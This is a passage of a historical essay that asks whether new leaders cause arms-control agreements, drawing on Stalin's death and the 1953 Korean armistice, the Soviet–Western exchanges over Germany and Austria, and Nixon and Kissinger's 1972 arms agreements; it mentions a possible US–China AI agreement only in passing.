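# How changes of leader opened the way to arms control and climate agreements, and what they suggest for AI

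## How a new leader can change what states agree to

Rival states have often reached agreements soon after one of them changed its leader. Richard Nixon became president of the United States in 1969 and signed two arms agreements with the Soviet Union in 1972. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and two years later signed the INF Treaty, under which both countries destroyed their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Barack Obama took office in 2009 and signed New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 2010. Political scientists use the term "leader turnover" for the replacement of one head of government or effective ruler by another, through election, death, resignation or removal. It is harder to say whether the new leader caused the agreement or whether it would have been signed anyway. The same question arises over climate policy, and over any future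 agreement on artificial intelligence between the United States and China.

Ronald Reagan's presidency shows how hard it is to tell whether a new leader made a treaty possible. Between November 1982 and March 1985 three Soviet leaders, Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, died in office, and Reagan signed no major arms treaty with any of them. The State Department's *383. Editorial Note* records that he went to the Soviet embassy in Washington the day after Chernenko's death to sign the condolence book, his third such trip. That evening his secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador that the president saw new opportunities in relations with Moscow. Of the three successions, only the last, which brought Mikhail Gorbachev to power, led to a major arms treaty, though Reagan was president throughout. Perhaps Gorbachev was a different kind of leader, or perhaps the Soviet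 Union had reached the point where anyone in his place would have made a deal.

### What it takes to make an agreement

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Leaders or their envoys first sign it, which settles the text and declares an intention to join. States later ratify it, giving the formal consent that makes it binding. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present approve, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 vote.

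Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979. While the Senate was considering it, there was an outcry in Washington over a Soviet brigade in Cuba. Matlock, later US ambassador in Moscow, writes that the Soviet leadership saw the outcry as an attempt to wreck ratification. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December. Carter then withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration, and it never came into force.

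Presidents can avoid the Senate's vote on a treaty by making an executive agreement, which rests on their own powers or on an ordinary majority in Congress. Such agreements are quicker to make but usually easier for a successor to drop. Donald Trump left the Paris climate accord and the Iran nuclear deal, neither of which Obama had submitted to the Senate as a treaty. Ratification does not rule out withdrawal, since Trump also left the Open Skies Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

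Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement, using satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspectors. Much of the bargaining between Washington and Moscow was over how many foreign inspectors a secretive state would let in.

In *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), the political scientist Goldfien defines hawks as leaders who favour coercion or confrontation in international politics, and doves as those who favour cooperation and compromise. He classifies leaders by what they believed before the diplomacy began. Classifying them by what they did later would make it true by definition that doves make peace. Reagan was a hawk by this standard. At his first press conference as president, he called détente, the relaxation of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s, a "one-way street".

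### Four ways a successor can matter

A new leader may simply want something different. In January 1762 Prussia was close to defeat in the Seven Years' War. Austrian armies were deep in Saxony and Silesia, and the Russians had sacked Berlin. Then the Russian empress Elizabeth died, and her successor, Peter III, idolised the Prussian king. According to Byman and Pollack's *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (2001), Peter made peace at once and ordered his armies home. His wife Catherine soon overthrew him, but the coalition against Prussia never recovered its advantage. Byman and Pollack expect individuals to matter most when institutions are in conflict, in times of great change, or where one person holds great power, as an eighteenth-century tsar did.

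A change of leader rarely leads straight to an agreement. Anwar Sadat succeeded Gamal Abdel Nasser in Egypt in 1970, and within months he surprised two American diplomats with a detailed proposal for an accord with Israel. One of them recalled, in testimony that Goldfien cites, that they had never heard anything like it from Nasser. Yet Egypt and Israel fought another war in 1973 and did not sign a peace treaty until 1979. Sadat's preferences made an agreement conceivable, but he still needed an Israeli government able and willing to give up the Sinai.

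A leader's private wishes may also matter less than the people who keep that leader in office, whom political scientists call the supporting coalition. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) argues that foreign policy is more likely to shift when the new leader relies on different groups from the predecessor. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview with Mattes (2023), contrasts a democracy such as the United States, where a winner needs about half the vote, with an oligarchy, where the support of 5 percent of the population may be enough. A new leader's coalition is therefore bound to share many members with the old one in such a democracy, but may share none in an oligarchy. Democracies also have legislatures, courts and civil servants who can block or delay a change the leader wants. When South Africa's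 government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, for instance, the courts required a parliamentary mandate, and the plan failed. These arguments suggest that a change of party in Washington may alter foreign policy less than a palace coup elsewhere.

A new leader is also free from a predecessor's commitments, though the evidence that this matters is thinner. A leader who began a war or denounced a treaty can't reverse that choice without admitting a mistake and hurting their own reputation, while a successor can blame someone else. Gorbachev had privately thought the invasion of Afghanistan wrong from the start, and under his leadership the Soviet army left. But he also wanted better relations with the West, so we can't tell whether the withdrawal happened because he wasn't tied to the original decision or because his aims differed from his predecessors'. The same freedom can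 also make agreements less secure, since the next leader may feel no more attached to the new agreement than this one felt to the old policy. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interest, institutions, and the reliability of international commitments*, raise this worry about democracies, which replace their leaders often and may therefore find it harder to make long-term promises that others believe.

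Finally, turnover can change how the rival reads a state's intentions. Robert Jervis, an American scholar of how leaders perceive one another, distinguished signals from indices, as Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo explain in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning both sides understand by convention, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one. An index is something observers believe is inseparable from the other side's real capabilities or intentions. Friendly words from a new leader are signals, and rivals discount them. When Brezhnev died, Reagan said he wanted a better relationship with the new leadership but that it must prove its sincerity by specific actions, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan expresses peace hope* from November 1982.

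Those actions did not come. Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, kept his post under Andropov and Chernenko, and an American arms negotiator recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that as one Soviet leader after another died, "The policies didn't change." Gorbachev replaced Gromyko within four months of taking office. Reagan's advisers took this as evidence, which no speech could have provided, that Gorbachev controlled foreign policy himself.

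### The structural explanation

Many scholars of international relations doubt that leaders matter much. A structural explanation traces an agreement to conditions that any leader would have faced, such as the balance of power, economic strain or technology. Its best-known theorist, Kenneth Waltz, held that a state's behaviour depends mainly on its power and geographic position relative to other states. Casler and Yarhi-Milo compare the states in such theories to billiard balls, whose movements can be predicted without looking inside them. In support of his view, Waltz argued that human nature is constant and so cannot explain why war and peace alternate. Byman and Pollack argue that human nature does vary, since a few people are thoroughly aggressive or greedy, a few are wholly generous, and most are a mixture. Differences between leaders could therefore help explain why some governments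 fight and others settle.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, make a stronger version of the structural case that doesn't depend on Waltz's logic. They start from the choices open to a government. A government with money to spare can arm, negotiate or wait, and two leaders may well choose differently. As the economic constraint tightens, the government has fewer choices. The more clearly the constraint points to one response, the less leaders' responses will differ. If it pointed clearly enough, a different leader would have done much the same.

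Brooks and Wohlforth go further, arguing that new ideas about foreign policy may themselves result from material pressure. A leader's new preferences would then be an effect of that pressure, not a separate cause. To check, they look at "old thinkers", hard-line Soviet officials who felt the economic pressure of the 1980s but resisted the new ideas. If these officials also came to accept retreat, the ideas mattered less than their admirers suppose. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that material pressure never fully determines a decision. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English objects that they still give too little weight to Gorbachev and the reformers around him. They replied that he had misunderstood their research design.

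Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, argues that far-reaching change needs both personal will and favourable circumstances, which is sensible but rather hard to disprove. Joseph Nye made a more specific claim in *How much does Trump matter?* (The Strategist, 2017): large forces made some kind of American primacy likely in the twentieth century, but leaders strongly affected its timing and type. Timing matters in arms control because the conditions that make an agreement possible may last only a few years. If a leader doesn't act in that time, a successor may be unable to reach one.

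### Why "new leader, then treaty" proves little

Two imaginary countries, Arvia and Belmark, are in an arms race. Belmark would sign a treaty at any time. Arvia spends 10 percent of its national income on arms in the first year and one percentage point more each year after that. A council of elders chooses Arvia's leader, and for the first five years it chooses hard-liners. In year 6, when spending reaches 15 percent, the elders lose patience and appoint a conciliator. The two countries sign a treaty in year 8, when Arvia's spending is at 17 percent.

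A historian who knows only the order of events cannot tell whether the conciliator brought about the treaty. Suppose that a burden of 17 percent is more than Arvia can bear, so that a hard-liner would also have signed in year 8. Then the cost of arms produced both the new leader and the treaty, and the new leader changed nothing. But if a hard-liner would have held out until the burden reached 25 percent, in year 16, the conciliator brought the treaty eight years early.

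The selection problem is that the people who choose leaders respond to the same conditions that make agreements attractive. Voters tired of a war elect the candidate who promises to end it. In March 1985 the ageing Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, picked its youngest member, and American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* treats the choice as a tacit admission that the old guard had failed. But the Politburo may have wanted only a more vigorous leader, and not what Gorbachev went on to do. The Russian succession of 1762 is better evidence, because Elizabeth had named Peter her heir in 1742, fourteen years before the fighting began, so nobody chose him with the war in mind.

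### Three tests for the cases

A new leader is more likely to have made the difference if the favourable conditions existed earlier without producing an agreement. If Arvia's burden had stood at 17 percent for six years under hard-liners who signed nothing, the cost of arms could not fully explain a later agreement. But the conditions are hard to date, because what matters is when a government grasped its situation, which may be long after the figures turned bad. The Soviet economy had been slowing for years before Gorbachev took office in 1985, which seems to favour him as the cause. However, Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, describes Wohlforth's argument that the highest Soviet policymakers began to agonise over the decline only in the early 1980s, and that new ideas reached them around 1982 or 1983. That leaves a gap of only two or three years before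 Gorbachev, and for most of it the men in charge were ill.

Judging whether the plausible alternative leader would have agreed requires a counterfactual, a reasoned claim about what would have happened had one thing been different. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, advises analysts to choose a small, easily imagined change, predict only its short-term effects, and test the claim against rival counterfactuals. Analysts should also ask whether other people would have adapted and produced the same outcome anyway. For example, an American president might have offered more to a tougher Soviet leader. Nye imagined the most plausible contender in office instead. He thinks that if Al Gore had become president in 2000, the United States would probably have gone to war in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. That change is small enough, since a few hundred votes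 in Florida decided the election.

Comparing a leader with the one before cannot replace this exercise, because the two may have faced different choices. Reviewers of a book on presidents and war, in an ISSF roundtable, pointed out that Lyndon Johnson in 1965 did not face the choices over Vietnam that John F. Kennedy had faced two years before. Hindsight also distorts the exercise, because people who know how a story ended tend to overrate how likely that ending was. Levy's example is the end of the Cold War, which seemed very improbable until it happened and inevitable soon afterwards. Jervis, who had argued for decades that leaders' perceptions matter, looked at the American presidents since the Cold War and decided that he could not clearly show that their differences had much effect on foreign policy.

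When a leader reverses policy while in office, that is good evidence that conditions caused the change, though not conclusive, since leaders do sometimes learn. Olaf Scholz became German chancellor in December 2021 and at first altered little, as Mattes would have expected, because his Social Democrats had also sat in the previous government. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Scholz promised to send Ukraine weapons and to raise defence spending to 2 percent of national income. The chancellor and his coalition were the same as in January, so the invasion must explain most of the change. Even then, Mattes notes, the government moved more slowly than Scholz's speech implied. The cause is less clear in the case of Reagan, who held office from 1981 to 1989 and ended it on far better terms with Moscow than he began. Historians still argue over whether he had changed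 his mind or was only dealing with a different negotiating partner.

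## Stalin's death in 1953 and the brief opening that followed

Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953, after about thirty years at the head of the Soviet Union. His death is unusually good evidence about leader turnover because nobody timed it to suit foreign policy. *The Death of Stalin* (Urschel 2003) reports that historians and former officials at a Library of Congress discussion concluded he had probably died of natural causes. One of them noted that Stalin's advisers had a motive for letting him die, since he was planning a purge that would have removed most of them, but that motive had nothing to do with the Cold War. Within weeks his successors had changed several of his policies. Some in the West thought that, for a limited period, agreements that had been out of reach might become possible.

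Several men took Stalin's place. Georgy Malenkov became prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov returned to the foreign ministry, Lavrenty Beria controlled the police and Nikita Khrushchev ran the party. At the funeral Malenkov spoke of long coexistence and peaceful competition between capitalism and socialism. A few days later he told the Soviet parliament that Moscow could settle all its disputes with other countries, including the United States, by agreement.

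Much of this was old. In *A Chance for Peace*, a study based on Russian archives, Roberts (2008) points out that Soviet diplomats had been proposing a peace pact among the great powers since 1949. By Moscow's own count, a petition for the pact had collected nearly 600 million signatures. Malenkov had called for the same pact in October 1952, in a speech that Stalin edited. Western diplomats who had heard these earlier appeals had little reason to be impressed by further peace overtures in March 1953.

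The policy changes were newer. Stalin's successors restored diplomatic relations with Israel, exchanged ambassadors with Yugoslavia, and dropped his claims to Turkish territory and to a share in controlling the Black Sea Straits. The Turkish claims were easy to give up because they had gained Stalin nothing, and Turkey had joined NATO the year before. The Korean War was a more serious matter.

### The decision to end the Korean War

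Armistice talks in Korea had begun in 1951, and by 1953 the two sides had agreed on almost everything except prisoners. China and North Korea demanded all of theirs back, while the US-led United Nations Command refused to send anyone home by force. On 22 February, while Stalin was still alive, the UN commander, General Mark Clark, proposed an exchange of sick and wounded prisoners.

On 19 March, two weeks after Stalin's death, the USSR Council of Ministers (1953) approved letters to Mao Zedong and the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung that gave detailed steps for ending the war. Kim and the Chinese commander would accept Clark's proposal, Beijing and Pyongyang would then issue statements, and Moscow would support them. The main concession was that prisoners who wanted to go home would go at once, while the rest would go to a neutral country that would settle their cases. India had proposed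 a similar compromise at the United Nations in late 1952, and the Soviet Union had voted against it.

Everyone followed the plan. The reply to Clark appeared on 28 March. The UN General Assembly's *Cablegram Dated 31 March 1953* (1953) shows that the Chinese premier sent his statement to New York, and on the same day Molotov submitted his own text to Malenkov (*Statement of Molotov, Minister of Foreign Affairs on the Korean Question*, 1953). On 2 May the USSR Council of Ministers (1953) went further and told Mao that the charges of American germ warfare in Korea, printed in communist newspapers, were fictitious. The two sides signed the armistice on 27 July. It stopped the fighting, but no peace treaty followed.

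There is a good case that Stalin's death brought about the Korean armistice. The terms had been available for months, and he had not accepted them. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, describes him as content to see the Americans waste resources in Asia while he prepared his army for a possible war in Europe. The structural explanation is that the war had become too expensive. It was taking nearly a third of China's budget, crops had failed in China's northern provinces, and Mao welcomed the new line from Moscow. But the war had been just as expensive in February, before Stalin died. Eisenhower later credited hints that he might use atomic weapons, but the best known of those went through India in late May, two months after the Soviet decision. Perhaps the cost would eventually have forced Stalin to settle, and his death only brought the armistice forward, but that still mattered a great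 deal because the war was killing people every week.

The letters of 19 March still accuse the Americans of seeking world domination and say that Moscow sees the international situation as it did before. Only the conclusion is new, that the allies need not "mechanically" continue the old line. Stalin's successors seem to have used their freedom from his commitment without changing what they believed about the enemy. It also doesn't seem to have mattered much which of them was in charge, since men who would soon clash over Germany went along with one another on Korea.

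### Eisenhower's conditions and Churchill's summit

Dwight Eisenhower had been the American president for only six weeks when Stalin died, and he took another six to reply. In *The Chance for Peace*, a speech to newspaper editors on 16 April, Eisenhower (1953) counted the cost of the arms race in civilian goods, saying that one heavy bomber cost as much as a modern school in each of more than 30 cities. He said that the new Soviet leaders were free to break with the past, and he asked them to show through their actions that they would.

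Eisenhower thought that some of these deeds needed only the will to do them. The Soviet Union could sign a treaty ending the occupation of Austria, or release the thousands of prisoners it still held from the Second World War. He said the first great step had to be an armistice in Korea, leading to free elections there and an end to communist attacks in Indochina and Malaya. He also wanted Germany united under an elected government, and the nations of Eastern Europe free to choose their own governments. As trust grew, he thought, the powers could limit their armed forces and ban atomic weapons, with inspection under the United Nations.

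Moscow could have met the first few conditions without giving up much, but the later ones would have meant surrendering most of what it had gained in 1945. Eisenhower also said in the speech that West Germany belonged in the Western defence system. He may therefore not have expected Moscow to agree. According to Ivie, in *Eisenhower's "Chance for Peace"*, the president and his advisers designed the speech as the start of an American peace offensive and saw a chance for a propaganda victory. The speech could have been both propaganda and a real offer, as could most Soviet statements that year.

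*Pravda*, the party newspaper, replied on 25 April with a long front-page article that Molotov had corrected and the whole leadership had reviewed. It rejected Eisenhower's criticisms but called for a German peace treaty and the withdrawal of all occupying troops. Roberts finds its tone much less belligerent than that of similar articles under Stalin.

John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, dismissed the Soviet gestures as "tactical retreats", according to the historian Lloyd Gardner, whose account Ullrich (2014) discusses in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56*. Gardner adds that Washington was already committed to rebuilding West Germany and Japan as allies. It therefore had little reason to explore offers that might disrupt that work.

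Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, was more curious. On 11 May he told the House of Commons that the leaders of the great powers should meet, and he did not ask for deeds first. He also suggested reassuring the Soviet Union with a new version of the Locarno pact of the 1920s, which had guaranteed frontiers between Germany and its western neighbours. *Pravda* was broadly favourable, though it complained that he had not mentioned the wartime agreements on a united Germany. Churchill had a stroke in June. In July the Western governments proposed a meeting of foreign ministers. The leaders did not meet until July 1955, three months after Churchill had left office.

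### East Germany and the fall of Beria

Germany was the hardest problem. The wartime allies had divided it into occupation zones, and since 1949 it had been two states, a communist one in the east and a larger one allied with the West. The United States wanted West German troops in the European Defence Community, a planned common army of six West European countries. The Soviet Union wanted a united Germany that stayed out of any such alliance.

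More than 120,000 people left East Germany for the West in the first four months of 1953. The historian Hope Harrison told the Library of Congress meeting that the East German leaders had asked to close the border in Berlin. Stalin's successors refused, and on 2 June they ordered the East Germans to stop rushing the move to socialism. In a statement prepared for the talks that followed, Malenkov wrote that two German states would mean a third world war, and that a united Germany would have to be a "bourgeois-democratic" one. Roberts found no other Soviet document on Germany as frank. It suggests that at least one of the leaders was willing to think about giving up a communist state.

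The East German government announced the milder course but kept the higher work quotas that people most resented. On 16 and 17 June protests grew into a revolt. According to an internal Soviet report, 450,000 people went on strike and over 330,000 demonstrated. Soviet troops quickly ended the revolt, and 29 people died, according to the same report. The revolt showed how weak the East German regime was.

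Beria's colleagues arrested him later that month, mainly because they feared he meant to seize power. When the Central Committee met in July to denounce him, they added the charge that he had wanted to give up East Germany. Khrushchev pressed this charge hardest, asking whether 18 million Germans were to go to the Americans. Malenkov, who had written a month earlier that a united Germany would have to be bourgeois, called Beria a bourgeois renegade for his position on Germany. From then on, rivals could attack any Soviet leader who offered a compromise on Germany. Khrushchev attacked Malenkov this way in February 1955, when he had him removed as prime minister, though their main quarrel was over economic policy.

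According to Ullrich, the historian Mark Kramer and most of his co-authors think any chance of a settlement had gone by the time of the uprising. Roberts disagrees, because the Soviet Union kept proposing German unity. Its note of 15 August again offered a provisional government for the whole country, but left out the withdrawal of all occupying troops as soon as that government was formed, an idea Soviet diplomats had favoured in the spring. After June, Soviet leaders could not be sure that the East German state would survive without Soviet troops.

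### What the powers agreed, and what they did not

The foreign ministers of the four powers met in Berlin in January and February 1954. The West insisted on free German elections first, after which the elected government could join any alliance it liked. Molotov wanted a provisional government first and a neutral Germany afterwards. He also proposed a security treaty for all of Europe, with the United States only as an observer, and the Western delegations laughed. He said that the clause on the American role could be changed.

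Seven weeks later Moscow did change it, and added that it would consider joining NATO. Molotov's memorandum to Khrushchev and Malenkov shows that he expected a refusal, which would make the West look bad and help the opponents of West German rearmament. But he also worked out the terms the Soviet Union should ask for if the West accepted. The Western governments refused in May.

The two sides did reach agreement on Austria. The four powers had occupied the country since 1945, and in Berlin Molotov had still wanted to keep a small force in Austria until Germany had a peace treaty. In 1955 Moscow dropped that condition. The powers signed the Austrian State Treaty on 15 May, their troops left, and Austria declared itself neutral. By then Stalin had been dead for more than two years and Malenkov was no longer prime minister. West Germany had just joined NATO, and the Soviet Union and its allies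 had signed the Warsaw Pact the day before the treaty. Moscow may have wanted to show the Germans what they could gain by being neutral. Stalin's death probably made the treaty easier to reach, but it explains less about Austria than about Korea.

In July 1955 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva to discuss Germany, European security and nuclear disarmament. Bischof and Dockrill (2000) note in *Cold War Respite* that the meeting produced no tangible results. At Geneva, Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air to guard against surprise attack. The Soviet leaders regarded this as spying and turned it down.

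Set against the demands of April 1953, the record at the end of 1955 looked like this:

| What Eisenhower had asked for | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Armistice in Korea | Signed in July 1953 |
| Free elections in a united Korea | None |
| End to attacks in Indochina and Malaya | Agreements of July 1954 ended the war in Indochina; the insurgency in Malaya went on |
| Austrian treaty | Signed in May 1955 |
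| Release of wartime prisoners | Moscow agreed in August 1953 to speed up the return of Germans |
| United Germany with an elected government | None |
| Free choice of government in Eastern Europe | None |
| Inspected limits on armed forces and atomic weapons | None |

Moscow had therefore done several of the things that Eisenhower had said would show good faith. The foreign ministers discussed Germany once more when they returned to Geneva in October 1955. The West offered a European security treaty in exchange for free German elections, and Dulles spoke of a remarkable degree of parallel thinking on security. Molotov flew home and on 6 November asked his colleagues to let him discuss elections. Khrushchev replied that the East Germans would say Moscow had betrayed them, and that "we can live with it another year". The rest of the leadership backed Khrushchev.

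### The argument over a missed opportunity

Osgood and Larres, in *The Cold War after Stalin's Death*, ask whether an East–West settlement in 1953 could have made the Cold War much less intense. Larres and the historian Joshua Rubenstein blame Western governments for never testing Moscow's intentions. Roberts thinks a more flexible early response from the West might have strengthened Molotov against Khrushchev and opened the way to a German settlement. He uses the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson's standard for a missed opportunity, which requires that both sides wanted an agreement and that a plausible sequence of events could have led to one.

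Vojtech Mastny, speaking at the Library of Congress, thought détente had been out of reach whatever the West did. He said Stalin's successors "were never secure enough to risk détente nor insecure enough to need it." The first half fits the record well, given Beria's arrest and execution. The second half fits less well, since they needed relief badly enough to end the Korean War and rescue an ally from collapse. But ending the war didn't require them to trust the United States or give up territory.

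Ullrich looks at the other side, and asks why Washington took until 1956 to accept that the Soviet Union had changed. He thinks that domestic politics and worries about allies played a part, but that the main reason was a fixed belief that the men in the Kremlin were still Stalinists. Officials fitted new evidence to this belief. A hostile act confirmed it, and a friendly one was a trick, so it is hard to see what Moscow could have done to change their minds. The belief lasted a long time in some cases. When the panel at the Library of Congress discussed whether the Soviet leaders had shown any conciliatory tone in 1953, Abbott Washburn, who had advised Eisenhower, said that he hadn't been aware of any. (Many officials were as suspicious of Gorbachev in 1985.)

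According to Ullrich, Khrushchev's February 1956 speech denouncing Stalin before a party congress finally persuaded Dulles. American officials reasoned that the Soviet leaders would not denounce Stalin lightly. The speech was an index in Jervis's sense, because it attacked the source of Khrushchev's own authority. Even then, Dulles admitted only in private that he had changed his mind.

Misperception does not explain all of this. Dulles had reason to dislike a Soviet peace policy even if it was sincere, because a sincere policy could break up the Western alliance just as well as a false one. After the Geneva summit, American officials studied polls from Britain, France, Italy and West Germany, in which 38 percent of people favoured replacing NATO with a security system that included both superpowers and only 19 percent preferred to keep NATO.

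The archives better support the claim that the West missed a chance to find out whether a settlement was possible than the claim that it missed a settlement. They show that Soviet diplomats took German unity seriously and that Malenkov, for a few weeks, was ready to consider what Moscow would have to give up for it. But they don't show either side giving way on the central question of whether a united Germany could join NATO, which Moscow refused to allow and the West refused to forbid. Even the proposal that Khrushchev blocked in November 1955 required Germany to be neutral, so the West would probably have rejected it. By Larson's standard, this evidence is not enough to show that a settlement was missed.

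A meeting of leaders in May or early June 1953 would still have been worth holding. It would have come before the uprising and Beria's arrest, when the Soviet leaders were undecided and none of them had been punished for being flexible. The main argument against it was that talks might delay West German rearmament and frighten allies. But the French parliament voted down the European Defence Community in August 1954 even though no such meeting had taken place.

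The new leaders in Moscow needed a response from Washington, which doubted them, and they were not secure enough to keep making offers until they got one. Washington's doubts and the leaders' insecurity probably made each other worse. Washington had little reason to bargain with leaders who might not last the year, and in Moscow a concession that the West had ignored was easy to present as weakness or treason. Korea and Austria avoided most of this difficulty because anyone could see whether the fighting had stopped and the troops had left. A settlement on Germany would have required one side to give up its half of the country, or its plans for it, and then rely on the other's promises for years.

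## Nixon, Kissinger and the agreements of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their main nuclear weapons in May 1972, nineteen years after Stalin's death. President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, signed two agreements in Moscow, covering missile defences and offensive missiles respectively. Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, had proposed the arms talks and come very close to starting them. The usual account credits Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, who also opened relations with communist China in those years.

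### What Johnson left behind

Johnson had offered Moscow a freeze on nuclear missiles in 1964. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, explains that Moscow refused because it was behind and a freeze would have kept it there. That October Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power, but no opening followed. In February 1965 Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam while Alexei Kosygin, the new Soviet prime minister, was visiting its capital. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Moscow then suspended most of its dealings with Washington for about two years. It made exceptions where its own interests were strong enough, as with the Outer Space Treaty of January 1967.

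In 1966 the Soviet Union began building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow to shoot down incoming warheads. Johnson feared a race in defences on top of the race in missiles, and in December he proposed freezing both. He met Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) calls this the first time Americans argued to Soviet leaders for limiting missile defences. Kosygin kept changing the subject. The Politburo had not authorised him to bargain, and Kieninger thinks the Soviet leaders wanted to wait until they had caught up in missiles. Johnson then ordered a small American ABM system, called Sentinel.

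A year later Kosygin agreed to talks, and both governments announced this on 1 July 1968. On 19 August the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad, and the next day Kosygin proposed that the arms talks open in Geneva on 30 September. The White House scheduled the summit announcement for 21 August, but on the night of the 20th Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, where a reforming communist government had alarmed Moscow. Johnson held back the announcement.

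Johnson still hoped for a summit before he left office. In mid-November 1968, after Nixon won the election, Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow reported that Moscow was "clearly ready to go". Nixon let Moscow know that he seriously objected, and Kissinger told a Soviet diplomat that such a meeting would be propaganda to embarrass the new administration. Clark Clifford, the defence secretary, warned that Nixon's team might need a year to get ready. On the day of Nixon's inauguration, 20 January 1969, the Soviet foreign ministry declared its willingness to talk, as Russian Life (2007) records. The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November that year. The change of president therefore delayed the talks at first, by most of a year.

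### What any president would have faced

By 1969 the Soviet Union was close to matching the United States in long-range missiles. The Americans had stopped building land-based ones at 1,054. In late 1966 the Pentagon had expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 by mid-1968, but by 1972 the Soviets had more than the Americans. Soviet leaders could now agree to a limit without accepting inferiority, while American leaders had lost the prospect of staying ahead in numbers by waiting.

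Both countries also had satellites that could photograph missile silos and submarine yards. Soviet leaders had refused in 1955 to let American aircraft photograph their territory, but satellites were now doing so without permission. The two sides could therefore verify a limit on launchers without sending inspectors, but the photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

The Vietnam War made a new missile race hard to pay for and even harder to defend in public. The historian Francis Gavin, whom Kieninger quotes, argues that Nixon would have liked to regain nuclear superiority but recognised that Americans were unwilling to make the effort. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over an amendment to stop Safeguard, Nixon's revised version of the Sentinel missile defence system, and Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break the tie. Because Congress might still block his missile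 defences, Nixon had good reason to trade them while Moscow thought them worth something.

The Soviet Union also faced a hostile China. Their alliance had broken down over the previous decade, and in 1969 their troops fought at several places along the border. According to the USC U.S.-China Institute's *Similar nightmares, different dreams* (2022), a Soviet official in Washington asked an American diplomat that August what the United States would do if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations.

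Two Soviet reactions to the war in Vietnam suggest how strong these pressures had become. In 1965 American air strikes froze relations. On 8 May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon announced that he was mining North Vietnam's harbours, and the Soviet leaders received him anyway. Nixon's diplomacy may explain part of the difference, but the Soviet leaders also had much more to lose in 1972 by turning an American president away.

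### The private channel and linkage

Kissinger told reporters that as a Harvard professor he had believed in the large forces of history, but that after joining the White House he decided individuals mattered. Joseph Nye repeats the story in Carnegie Council's *Presidential Leadership and the Creation of the American Era* (2013), and points out that people's views on this question may depend on the position they hold.

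Kissinger bypassed the officials conducting the arms talks. By the end of 1970 the talks had stalled. Moscow wanted to limit ABM systems first and leave missiles for later. Nixon wanted to limit both together, because the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly and he thought Safeguard, the American ABM system, was the best thing he had to trade. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger privately told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the United States would accept an ABM agreement if Moscow started no new land-based missiles while the two sides negotiated fuller limits. The secretary of state, the secretary of defence and the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, did not know about this private channel. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, follows the bargaining through the tapes Nixon secretly made of his own conversations.

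Nixon and Kissinger also used linkage, in which progress on one issue depended on what the other side did about another. The four powers that had occupied Berlin since the war were negotiating over the city's status, and Kissinger believed that the Soviets badly wanted an agreement. He was prepared to stall those talks to get his way on missiles, even if the delay brought down the West German government. In late May 1971 he told the American ambassador to drag them out. The Soviets had used the same method on Johnson by making arms talks wait for settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East.

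In late April Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets had accepted the basic bargain, and on 20 May Nixon announced it on television. Kissinger expected the details to follow easily, but they took another year, partly because he and Dobrynin had left so much vague. By his own account, Smith pointed out when he finally learned of the deal that it did not seem to cover missiles on submarines. The two delegations then argued over whether to negotiate the agreements at the same time or start with the ABM agreement. Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow in April 1972 to rescue the talks, and he was still settling details after Nixon had arrived for the summit.

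Nixon and Kissinger argued that the normal process could never have produced an agreement. Smith and other supporters of arms control thought the secrecy caused more problems than it solved. The question of submarines supports Smith's view, since his delegation would have raised it at once, and instead it went unsettled for months. But the official talks had made no progress for a year before Kissinger stepped in.

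Nixon had little interest in the weapons. Two weeks before the summit he said of the arms talks, "I couldn't care less about it," according to Kieninger. But he badly wanted credit for an agreement. On the tapes he often mentions how much John F. Kennedy had gained politically from the nuclear test ban of 1963, and he worries that the State Department will get the praise for his own agreement. He and Kissinger also had the larger aim of giving Soviet leaders so much to gain from good relations that they would behave more cautiously elsewhere.

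### The approach to China

Nixon had made his name as an enemy of communist China. In a debate with Kennedy in 1960 he said that the Chinese communists wanted the world. But in 1967 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States could not afford to leave China "forever outside the family of nations". Mao Zedong read the article in translation, and after the 1968 election he ordered the publication of Nixon's inaugural address in China.

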